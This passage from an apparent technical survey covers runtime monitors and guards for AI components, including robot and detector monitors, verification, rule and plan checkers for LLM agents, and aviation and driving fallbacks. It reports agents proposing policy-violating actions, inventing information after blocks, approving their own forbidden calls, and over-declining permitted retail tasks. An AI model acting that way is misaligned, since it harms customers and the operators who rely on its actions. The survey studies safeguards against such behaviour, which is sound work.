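| Activations, with failed runs as training examples | 0.930 | 0.896 | 0.12 ms |
| Activations, progress probe | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.026 ms |

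On familiar tasks, the large external model did about as well as the best activation monitor when trained on the same successes and failures. The main advantage of internal access here was speed, because the robot's model computes the activations anyway. On new tasks, the two best monitors and the worst one all used activations. Estimating progress carried over to new tasks, but measuring how unusual the activations were did not.

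These values make the monitors look more useful than they would be in practice, because many alarms come late in the run, when they are of little use if the robot has already dropped a glass, for example. With false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.930 had caught 8% of failures halfway through the run and 77% by the end. The progress probe had caught 19% halfway through and 64% by the end.

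Results also vary considerably between tasks. *ReAP* (2026) tests monitors on three tasks with physical robots and scores them by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on failed runs and their accuracy on successful runs. A monitor called FIPER scored 0.80 when the robot picked up cubes but 0.51 when it folded cloth, which is no better than guessing. The study's new monitor scored between 0.71 and 0.90.

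### Predicting when a detector misses people

Missed objects are particularly hard for output monitors to catch, because the output may contain no trace of the error. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict when a detector would miss people. It compares the detector's activations with features that DINO, a general vision model, extracts separately from the same image. The researchers labelled each training photograph by whether the detector had found everyone in it. The monitor learned to align the two sets of features when the detector had succeeded, and it raises an alarm when they diverge.

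On 2,693 test photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of people. The researchers set the monitor to reject about 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. In the images that the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of people. Standard methods for recognizing unfamiliar inputs, applied to the same activations as the monitor, raised the share from 64.3% to only about 65%, and their AUROC was between 0.525 and 0.543. The larger improvement therefore required examples of the detector's errors as well as access to its activations.

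A monitor trained on the same labels but using only the external DINO features reached 69.1%. This is the best evidence in these studies that internal access can help. However, Zimmermann and colleagues did not test an external monitor that also used the detector's boxes and confidence scores, which might have supplied some of the missing information. The benefit was smaller on unusual images, such as cartoons, sketches and scenes in bad weather. On those images, the share of people found rose from 29.1% to 34.2% on average, and a simple distance measure reached 32.8%.

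### When the outputs contain enough

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tests whether internal access adds anything to a good external monitor. The two networks tested were LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, and VAD, which plans a car's path. The study compares three monitors for each network, one trained on internal states, one on information available from outside, and one on both.

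LaneSegNet's external monitor used measurements of the predicted lanes, such as their confidence and curvature and whether any were duplicates. VAD's external monitor used only 24 numbers, which described the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path, while its internal monitor used 512. The table gives the AUROC for several definitions of failure.

| Failure | Internal states | External information | Both |
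|---|---|---|---|
| Lane map more than 0.5 m off on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Planned path more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Planned path more than 1 m too far to one side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Planned path touches the road edge when the human's does not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Planned path passes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |

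The external monitor was better or about equal in every row, and adding internal states brought no statistically clear improvement. In the second and third rows, the external monitor had an advantage because the definition of failure uses the planned path, which the monitor has access to. The last two rows are a fairer test because the monitor had no information about the road edge or other road users.

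For failures defined as either a 2 m deviation or a collision, the internal monitor reached an AUROC of 0.844. This was higher than the AUROC from the car's motion and the command (0.753) or from the planned path and the command (0.815), but lower than that from all the external information together (0.900). Testing only one part of the external information would therefore have made internal access look valuable. The robot and person-detection studies are open to this criticism, because neither tested the strongest available combination of external information.

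A detector can also achieve a high AUROC by making an easy distinction. Advani and colleagues found that the driving command alone predicted when VAD's planned direction would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. On sharp turns, where a warning would be most useful, all the monitors performed close to chance.

A network computes its outputs from its internal states, so those states must contain the information that led to the outputs. The result therefore shows only that fairly simple monitors, trained on this much data, did not extract anything more from them. Advani and colleagues tested only two networks, and they judged the planned paths against recorded traffic that could not react to the car.

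Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found a similar redundancy in image classifiers. Most detectors that use internal features add little to the confidence score, because the score already reflects what they measure. But Shin and Kim also found variations in the features that the score does not reflect. CANARY, their own detector for confident errors, matched or improved on the score in 382 of 385 tests with changed data, and the gains were largest where the score performed poorly.

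These studies do not support a general rule that a monitor needs access to the model's internals. Monitoring with internal access requires fewer resources, and that access can help when an error leaves little trace in the output. When the outputs are detailed, as with a planned path, external information alone may work just as well. Having examples of the component's failures often matters more than the level of access.

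### Proving properties of the network itself

Full access also allows formal verification, in which a program uses the weights to prove that a network has a property for every input in a given range. A leading tool is α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition for such tools from 2021 to 2025, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). Engineers express the property as F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, where each number in the input may vary within fixed limits. For a classifier, F could be the score of the right label minus the highest score of any other label. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the procedure:

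1. The tool calculates a linear function that is never greater than F anywhere in the box.
2. If the lowest value of this function is above zero, F is too, and the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, the tool splits the box into smaller ones and repeats the calculation for each. The approximation becomes more accurate as the boxes shrink.

Suppose F(x) = 0.5 + max(0, x) − x, with x between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0.5, so the property holds. A crude lower bound replaces max(0, x) with 0, which gives 0.5 − x. Its minimum is −0.5, so the bound doesn't prove the property. If we split the range at zero, max(0, x) equals x in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. F is exactly 0.5 in the upper half and at least 0.5 in the lower half, which proves the property. Real networks contain many such terms, and the number of splits can become unmanageable.

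The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of test problems, and the organisers ran the tools on hardware of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition again compared the tools' speed and the size of problem they could handle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). As an example of the network sizes now within reach, *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) applied α,β-CROWN to image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. An addition to the tool let it settle more of the properties. The vision and language part of the robot model π0.5 has about three billion parameters, roughly 100 times as many as the largest of these classifiers.

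The properties are also narrow. A typical proof for an image classifier shows that its answer stays the same if every pixel of one image changes slightly. If the image shows a pedestrian, the proof does not cover the same pedestrian from another angle, and nobody can define the set of all pedestrian images by giving a range of values for each pixel. Verification is more useful when the input is a few measured quantities, as with the aircraft collision adviser, because a proof can then cover the whole range of situations.

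### Why better detection is not a guarantee

The Simplex proof requires a check that never passes an unsafe action, but a benchmark can only estimate how often a detector misses an error. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of errors, engineers would need to test it on about 300 independent errors, and it would have to catch them all. The network in the runway test made about 450 errors, so even a perfect score would have supported only a slightly stronger claim, and the monitors caught fewer than half. An estimated miss rate also applies only to errors like those in the test. Performance can drop sharply under other conditions, as the activation monitor's did on noisy images.

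Catching more errors does not necessarily improve the whole system. In *Centaur* (2025), the best uncertainty measure identified 62.8% of the cases in which a learned driving model would fail. Switching to a cautious fallback in response lowered the overall driving score, and the score fell further when the monitor identified more failures. The fallback was so conservative that it often lowered the score by more than avoiding the failures raised it.

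Some errors need no response. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann studied two networks that guide an aircraft along a runway. Both made noticeable errors when tested alone, but both kept the simulated aircraft on course because the steering controller could tolerate them. A monitor that stopped the aircraft for each error would not have made it safer.

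An imperfect detector can still be used in front of an assured guard, as long as the detector's response cannot prevent the guard from acting in time.

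## Experiments with language models: rules on actions and declining to answer

A monitor for a runway detector has to judge an image, which is difficult even with access to the network. Tool calls are easier to examine, and a language model that operates software tools, known as an agent, acts through them. The agent receives a request in ordinary language and works through it with a series of calls, such as one that looks up an airline reservation and one that cancels it. Each call names a tool and its inputs, and has no effect until conventional software executes it. A safeguard can therefore read every call in advance and hold it for a second or two, which a car's safeguard can't do with a brake command.

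The requirement is harder to state precisely. A braking rule consists of distances and speeds, but an airline's cancellation policy is written for human staff, and engineers have to turn it into conditions that software can check. Language models can draft the translation, but someone has to check the result. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal notation. Its output was valid notation in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better. Errors of this kind are still easy to overlook, because a valid rule with the wrong meaning runs normally and reports no violations.

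Some requirements cannot be written as rules about tool calls. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that such rules cannot check the meaning of free text. For example, a rule can require approval before an email is sent, but it cannot determine whether the email is misleading.

### A rule with three parts

AgentSpec is a language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies a trigger, a condition and a response, as He and Yu (2026) explain in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*. Suppose an airline allows a cancellation only if the passenger has not yet flown any part of the trip. A rule of this form would work as follows:

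1. The trigger is a proposed call to the cancellation tool.
2. The condition is that nothing recorded so far in the session confirms that all flights on this reservation are unused.
3. The response is to block the call. Other possible responses are to log it or redirect it.

The agent can then check the flights and propose the cancellation again.

According to its developers' results, as summarised by Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by agents that write code, all hazardous actions by agents that act in a physical or simulated space, and all rule violations in tests of autonomous driving. Each rule took milliseconds to evaluate.

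Another team's comparison gave more mixed results. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) translated an airline's policy into AgentSpec rules and tested them on 50 customer requests. With GPT-5.4-mini, violations fell from 29 to 8, and the share of requests the agent completed without a violation rose from 34% to 50%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, violations fell only from 28 to 21, and the share completed without a violation fell from 30% to 26%. The remaining violations may partly reflect limits on what the rules can examine. According to Kekatos and colleagues, rules in systems of this type typically inspect the pending call and at most a marker set earlier in the session, whereas many airline rules compare several calls.

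### Estimating the chance of reaching a bad state

A rule of this kind acts at the last moment, when the agent has already proposed the forbidden call. ProbGuard, first published as Pro2Guard, tries to intervene earlier. It uses recorded runs to build a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from each situation to each possible next one. From this it calculates the probability p(s) that the agent will eventually reach an unsafe state from its current situation s:

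p(s) = Σ T(s, s′) × p(s′),

where T(s, s′) is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The value of p is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe end to the task.

Suppose an agent controls a household robot that is holding a bowl with a metal spoon in it. In recorded runs, the robot put the bowl on the table 80% of the time, which ended the task safely, and in the microwave 20% of the time. Once the bowl was in the microwave, the robot switched the microwave on in half of the cases and took the bowl out in the other half. If p is the probability of danger while the robot holds the bowl and q is the probability once the bowl is in the microwave, then p = 0.2q and q = 0.5 + 0.5p, so p is about 11% and q is about 56%. With a threshold of 30%, the safeguard would let the robot carry the bowl but would intervene once the bowl was in the microwave, before the robot could switch the microwave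 on.

Dantas and colleagues report that ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% in tests with household agents, which still completed 80.4% of tasks. In autonomous driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms, though typical warnings may have come much closer to the violation. The survey found no figure for the delay that ProbGuard adds.

A third of the unsafe behaviour remained, so ProbGuard is better suited to early warning than to being the final guard. Unlike a fixed rule, it also depends on how the agent behaves. If the supplier updates the model, that behaviour may change, and engineers need to re-estimate the probabilities from new recordings.

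### Checking the plan before the first action

Blocking an action can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task, possibly after steps that it cannot undo. Soteria, the system that He, Desai and colleagues developed, has the agent write a plan and checks it before the first tool call:

1. Once for each domain, a language model drafts formal rules from the policy document, and people check and correct them. Each tool also gets a contract, which specifies what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards.
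2. For each request, the agent's model writes a plan as a graph of steps, with conditions that determine which step comes next.
3. Dafny, a conventional program verifier, checks three properties. Every call must satisfy its contract, the plan must not be able to get stuck, and every path through it must obey the policy.
4. If a check fails, the model receives the error and revises the plan, up to eight times. If no version passes every check, the system continues with the best one.
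5. During the task, a monitor compares each actual call with the rules and blocks any that would break one. The agent then consults the plan for another way forward.

Formally, the airline's rule about unused flights says that for every call c that cancels a reservation, an earlier call c′ must check the same reservation and return "no flights flown". In one example, the agent plans to look up the reservation, calculate how long ago the customer booked, and cancel if it was within 24 hours. The plan doesn't include a check for whether the customer has flown, so the verifier rejects it before the agent acts on the reservation. The monitor applies the same rule again during the task, in case the agent departs from the corrected plan.

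He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks in three groups: airline reservations, retail orders, and work with files and documents. The table shows the results for the 50 airline tasks. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without any violation.

| Model | Successes, no safeguard | Successes, AgentSpec | Successes, Soteria | Violations, no safeguard | Violations, AgentSpec | Violations, Soteria |
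|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 50% | 60% | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 36% | 62% | 25 | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 26% | 70% | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | 56% | 88% | 11 | 7 | 0 |

Soteria also had no violations in the other two groups. The monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, so this result shows that the monitor works as designed, but not that the rules capture the whole policy. The researchers in fact corrected some wrongly translated rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

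The success rates are more informative, but they come from a single attempt at each task. In five repeats of the airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, with only three revisions allowed per plan, Soteria averaged a 50.8% success rate and AgentSpec 48.0%. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so Soteria's advantage may be small with this model. AgentSpec still averaged 4.4 violations per run of the 50 tasks.

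In another test, agents given verified plans but no monitor did not reliably follow the plans. GPT-5.4-mini committed 12 violations and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. The monitor is therefore necessary for conformance, and the plan mainly helps the agent finish the task.

Soteria can also reduce the number of completed tasks. On the file and document tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without a safeguard and 18.6% with Soteria. However, only 11.6% of the runs without a safeguard were both complete and free of violations.

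The monitor added negligible delay compared with the model's response time. Planning took longer, with a median of 0.53 seconds per conversation turn for GPT-5.4-mini and 2.67 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. For both models, planning took roughly eight seconds or more in about one turn in a hundred. The cost per airline task rose from 3 to 13 cents with GPT-5.4-mini and from 32 to 80 cents with Claude Opus 4.6.

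Checking the plan also helps with requirements that something must eventually happen, which a monitor cannot enforce by blocking actions. For example, one rule for the file tasks is that the agent must read each file back after writing it. Soteria verifies that every successful path in the plan includes this step. It also looks for missing steps when the task ends, so it detects a skipped read only after the file has been written.

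### Permitted actions and correct results

An agent can follow every rule and still not complete a customer's task. Dantas and colleagues measure the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and without a violation. They describe a study of customer service tasks in which a safeguard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. After a block, the agents often kept proposing other unsafe actions, some using invented information, and never finished the task.

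This finding comes from a single study of two fairly small open models, and Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest certainty rating. The much higher success rates with Soteria, on a later version of the same benchmark, suggest that such a large gap is avoidable. What happens after a call is blocked also matters. Agent-C, another system in the survey, generates a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised the share of conforming runs from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

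An agent can produce a wrong result without taking a forbidden action. *SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to remove the long-term trend from quarterly economic data. Its instructions specified a smoothing value of 1,600, but the agent used 100, which is meant for annual data, and the final correlation was wrong. No ordinary safety rule would forbid that number. SkillSentry compares the agent's actions with the written procedure, gives advice at each step, and does not accept a final answer until the agent has completed the required steps. Across 15 procedures, it raised the average success rate by 24.1% and made repeated runs more consistent. This approach suits routine work best because it needs an existing procedure.

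An action can also pass a rule because the facts supplied to the rule are false. If the airline's database wrongly shows that a ticket is unused, a cancellation can satisfy the formal rule and still break the policy. A braking guard that receives the wrong distance has the same weakness. The problem is worse when the facts come from the model, because the safeguard then relies on the component it is supposed to check.

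Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this effect with agents that manage computing infrastructure. Before each change, a safeguard compared version numbers to check whether a record had changed since the agent read it. When the model had to supply the number of the version it had read, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, because some models often gave the wrong number. When the system used its own log of what the agent had read, no unsafe changes occurred under the tested conditions.

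He and Yu apply the same principle more broadly. In their design, the model can only propose an action, and separate software checks the proposal against the policy and the true state of the system. In the developers' own benchmark of a prototype for cloud infrastructure, the policy check blocked 93% of unsafe proposals and a consistency check rejected the other 7%, with a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds.

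### How often rules block harmless actions

Rules that are too general often raise false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues tested five rules meant to work for any agent, which require approval before an agent deletes something, switches off a protection, makes a payment, sends data out or changes a device's settings. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, through a monitor. At least one rule fired in 36 of 123 harmless runs by GPT-4o (29.3%). Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Across 22 models, the rate ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%.

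The main cause was that the recordings contain no approvals, so the condition "no earlier approval" was always true and the monitor fired at every action of a listed type. It fired in 79.2% of harmless runs in banking tasks, where legitimate requests often involve payments, and in 11.1% in travel tasks. The 29.3% therefore shows what happens when a monitor lacks the history that its rules refer to, and is not a general false alarm rate for rules on agents. It also counts runs in which the monitor would have stepped in rather than failed tasks, since no agent ran again with the monitor in place.

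The same rules fired in 70.1% of the runs in which an attacker had successfully misled the agent. They fired before the final harmful step in 52.4% of these runs, and only at that step in another 17.7%. If one run in a hundred were such an attack, only about one alarm in 42 would be correct at these rates. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

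The infrastructure study by Zheng and colleagues shows that more specific conditions can avoid many false alarms. In one example, an agent reads that a data snapshot passed validation and prepares to put it into use, but another program changes the record first. The action is still safe if the change is only a note for auditors, but not if validation has since failed. The researchers tested 16 operations on a real database with both harmless and harmful changes. They also tested five hazards that the operations' stated conditions did not mention.

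| What the safeguard checks | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safe completions, all cases | Unstated hazards stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% | 3 of 5 |
| Whether this record has changed | 80% | 38.1% | 3 of 5 |
| Whether the action's conditions still hold | 0% | 74.4% | 0 of 5 |

All three checks stopped every harmful change that the stated conditions covered. The most specific check caused no false alarms, but it missed all five unstated hazards. The cruder checks stopped three of those five because they reacted to any change. Engineers who know exactly what makes an action safe should check those conditions, while those who are unsure may prefer a crude check and accept more false alarms. The mix of harmless and harmful changes was part of the experiment's design, so the completion rates would differ in a real system.

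Adding a missing condition may not be enough if other programs act at the same time. One unstated hazard was deleting a file that another program had just started to use. Checking for such uses worked if they were already recorded, but all 100 test deletions were unsafe when the other program was recording its use at the same moment. The problem disappeared only when both programs had to reserve the file before acting on it.

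The message an agent receives after a block also affects what it does next. Zheng and colleagues tested this in cases where repeating the action could not be safe. When the message reported only that the version had changed and the agent received a possibly outdated copy of the data, agents tried again 48.2% of the time. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and gave the current value. The safeguard would have blocked the repeated attempts too, but an agent that makes fewer of them is less likely to get stuck.

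### When to decline

A language model has a fallback that a car lacks, which is to decline the request or pass it to a person. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and silence scores 0. If the probability that the answer is right is p, answering scores p − (1 − p)c on average. This is above zero when

p > c / (1 + c).

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses c points. The model should answer when its probability of being right is above c / (1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1, 90% for c = 9 and 99% for c = 99. Declining to answer usually has a downside too, such as making a customer wait or taking up an employee's time. If declining loses s points, the threshold falls to (c − s) / (1 + c). With c = 9 and s = 1, it is 80%.

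The calculation is useful only if the system has a good estimate of p. The simplest source is the confidence the model states when asked, and Zheng and colleagues tested whether this could identify unsafe actions. Most of the models gave nearly all their proposals a confidence in the top tenth of the scale. For the models that never declined, 41.7% of the actions would have been unsafe without a safeguard. If c = 9 and every other action counts as right, carrying out all of these proposals would score an average of about −3.2 points each, so declining them all would be better.

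Calibrating the stated confidence would not have helped much, because the scores hardly distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones. Their AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.57, and random guessing gives 0.5. Calibration would have given nearly every proposal a confidence of about 58%, so the system would have accepted all of them or none, depending on the threshold. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, did no better.

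Some models declined on their own, but not in the right cases. One small model declined 14.8% of the tasks, and about 41% of its remaining actions were unsafe, almost the same share as for models that never declined.

This was an especially hard test of stated confidence, because the danger came from changes that the models could not observe. Even a model that judged its own knowledge perfectly would have missed them. Stated confidence therefore cannot replace a check of the system's current state, but the test did not measure how well models recognise the limits of their knowledge when they have all the relevant information.

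In one comparison from the Soteria experiments, the model received the full airline policy and judged each proposed action before the system carried it out. This check reduced violations from 29 to 23 with GPT-5.4-mini, but the number stayed at 25 with Gemini 3 Flash and at 11 with Claude Opus 4.6. These results suggest that a model often approves the forbidden actions it proposes, much as two perception models can fail on the same image.

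Models can also decline too often. In the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without a safeguard made the required change in only 57% of the cases that needed one. It passed 23 tasks to human staff. In one, it took 11 steps to identify the customer, the order and the product, then handed the case over instead of making the exchange. He et al. attribute such failures to a lack of confidence. With Soteria's plans, the same model made the required change every time.

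An evaluation should therefore record whether declining was appropriate. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that advise chemical plant operators. It scores the diagnosis and the proposed action separately, because a model can identify a cooling failure correctly and still recommend a step that exceeds its authority or relies on a faulty sensor. When the evidence is poor, holding, verifying and passing the decision to a person all count as valid actions. In one test case, the system has no authority to act on the plant, and the right answer is to escalate.

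### Uncertainties that interact

Each of these safeguards deals mainly with one kind of error, but errors in a system built on language models can combine. One agent may store an invented result in shared memory, and a second agent may retrieve it and use it as input for a tool without making any mistake of its own. *Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems* (Vaidhyanathan, Villegas and colleagues, 2026) proposes that engineers work out how two uncertainties interact before choosing a countermeasure. The two may be independent, one may outweigh the other, they may amplify each other, or they may have contradictory effects.

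In the first example, a service runs language models for many users. Requests and answers both vary in length, and together these variations cause much longer delays than either would alone. The service can process requests in groups, which increases total throughput but may delay short requests. It can also predict the length of each answer before starting, or send simple requests to a smaller model, which saves money but makes the quality less consistent.

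The second example is a group of agents that manage cloud infrastructure. Their stored information may be out of date, and each model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. Vaidhyanathan and colleagues argue that outdated information is the bigger problem, because more room for text does not help if the text is wrong. This suggests refreshing the stored information when its quality declines, although this slows retrieval. Oddly, the countermeasure they select is summarising long histories, which addresses the limit on text and can lose information.

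In the third example, a language model predicts whether a change to a software system will cause a failure. Errors in what the model has learned outweigh noise in the measurements, so the proposed remedies are to train it on artificial failure data, combine several models, or give it outside knowledge. Combining models increases cost and delay.

These proposals are a way to organise design decisions. The paper illustrates them but does not measure their effects. It warns that combined countermeasures can create problems that none of them causes alone, but it also assumes that a combination keeps every benefit of its parts, which is doubtful. In the first example, sending requests to different models is meant to even out delays, but processing them in groups can lengthen the longest ones. Engineers would have to test the combination to see which effect is stronger.

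## The record of fallbacks in deployed systems

Researchers testing a safeguard choose when the AI component fails and under what conditions, but a fallback in service has to work in whatever situation arises. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has flown on F-16 fighters since late 2014, is one fallback with a long public record. It takes over the controls when an aircraft is about to hit the ground.

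### A last-second override for fighter pilots

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a rescue from May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor shouted over the radio and a warning sounded in the cockpit, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

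Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. Warnings had not solved the problem. According to Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, a study in 2005–06 found that the rate of such crashes had not changed despite numerous warning systems. Auto GCAS acts without waiting for the pilot:

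1. It uses the navigation system to locate the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It calculates a profile of the nearby ground that the aircraft could reach.
4. It compares the path with this profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger is over.

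This task suits an outside check unusually well. The ground does not move, so engineers can store its shape in advance, and the aircraft's position comes from conventional navigation. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that guards in cars, by contrast, usually need AI to perceive other road users. The fallback is also nearly always safe, because the air above a diving aircraft is usually empty. The developers built a separate system for collisions between aircraft.

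However, the black box that Auto GCAS guards is a human pilot. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) stresses that the system contains no machine learning and that a person flies the aircraft until it intervenes. The method would work the same way with an AI pilot, but the results might differ. Suppose the guard fails 2% of the times an aircraft needs it. If a human pilot needs it once in 100,000 flights, the aircraft hits the ground once in five million flights. If an AI pilot needs it once in 1,000 flights, the aircraft hits the ground once in 50,000. An AI pilot might also get into dives that no human would, and the guard could fail more often in those. Hobbs and colleagues therefore want such guards to add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not to replace it.

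### A limit of 1.5 seconds

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked three principles, from most to least important: do not harm the pilot or the aircraft, do not get in the way of the mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and they had often done so with earlier warning systems that raised too many false alarms.

To find out how late the system should act, test pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. From these flights, the engineers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

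Earlier designers had defined false alarms by height above the ground, regardless of how fast the aircraft was descending. During the 2016 dive, the F-16 lost at least 900 feet per second on average, so 1.5 seconds corresponded to at least 1,350 feet. In a descent of 100 feet per second, the same 1.5 seconds would correspond to only 150 feet.

The same 1.5 seconds must also cover every error in the terrain map, the aircraft's measured position and the model of the pull-up. If these errors could add up to two seconds, engineers would have to accept either some recoveries that annoy pilots or some that come too late. Engineers designing braking guards for cars face the same choice, but the guards' estimates of the surroundings have much larger errors.

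Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The researchers also warn that pilots who trust it too much may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. Symbols on the display show how close the system is to taking over, which could help a pilot skim the ground. Early recoveries would not annoy an AI pilot, so engineers could use a wider margin and leave out the off switch, though they would still interrupt the mission.

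### Counting rescues

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, which the company helped develop, with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. More than 600 F-16s had the system at the time. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably as of an earlier date. By 2022 the Air Force was crediting the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

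Analysts can disagree about what counts as a rescue. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three rescues of F-22s, whereas Lockheed Martin considers only one definite. In that one, over Alaska in 2020, the system pulled the aircraft out of a dive at about 2,600 feet after the pilot became disoriented. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* describes an event over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016 in which the system only gave a warning and the pilot recovered the aircraft. The Safety Center still counted it because the pilot had been unaware of the danger and, without the warning, would probably have hit the water or gone below the permitted height.

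The rescue of an unconscious pilot is much clearer evidence, because analysts can calculate where the aircraft was heading. Even so, the counts include only successes. They show that the system has worked about a dozen times, but calculating how often it fails would require the number of unwanted recoveries, flight hours and crashes of equipped aircraft. The developers' 98% figure is a design target for the share of past accidents the system could have prevented. The number of rescues would also rise if pilots took more risks because they relied on the system.

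The US Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS, according to Aviation Week (2026). Its Super Hornets had only a warning system, and the Navy stated in its 2026 budget request that Auto GCAS could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades.

### Uber: a wrong picture and a disabled backup

The Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in March 2018 first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. A car at 60 km/h, for example, covers 93 m in that time and needs 28 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official account by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board.

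IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it treated her as a new object and could no longer use her earlier positions to predict her path. While it labeled her an "unknown object", it assumed she was standing still. The investigators also found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, as she did. The software did not identify a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

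By then the car could not have stopped in time, but it could have slowed down. In the 60 km/h example, a car 1.2 seconds from impact is 20 m away, and full braking over that distance would reduce its speed at impact to about 32 km/h. But Uber's engineers had added a function called action suppression to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, and it held back the response in the final second.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brake, which Uber disabled during automated driving. IEEE Spectrum attributes this to possible interference between the brake's radar and Uber's sensors. *NTSB Sheds New Light on Self-Driving Uber's Fatal Pedestrian Collision* quotes another explanation from the investigators' earlier report, that Uber did not allow emergency braking under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

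That left the person in the driver's seat as the fallback, as in many driver assistance systems. The car was not designed to alert her, and police determined that she had been watching a television programme. She took the steering wheel less than a second before impact and braked only afterwards.

The Uber crash began when the system misperceived its surroundings, the kind of error a guard exists to handle. Uber and the Auto GCAS engineers both wanted to avoid false alarms. The Auto GCAS engineers measured how late a recovery could start and still succeed, while Uber delayed or removed the automatic response and relied on a person who received no warning.

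### Cruise: a fallback that caused harm

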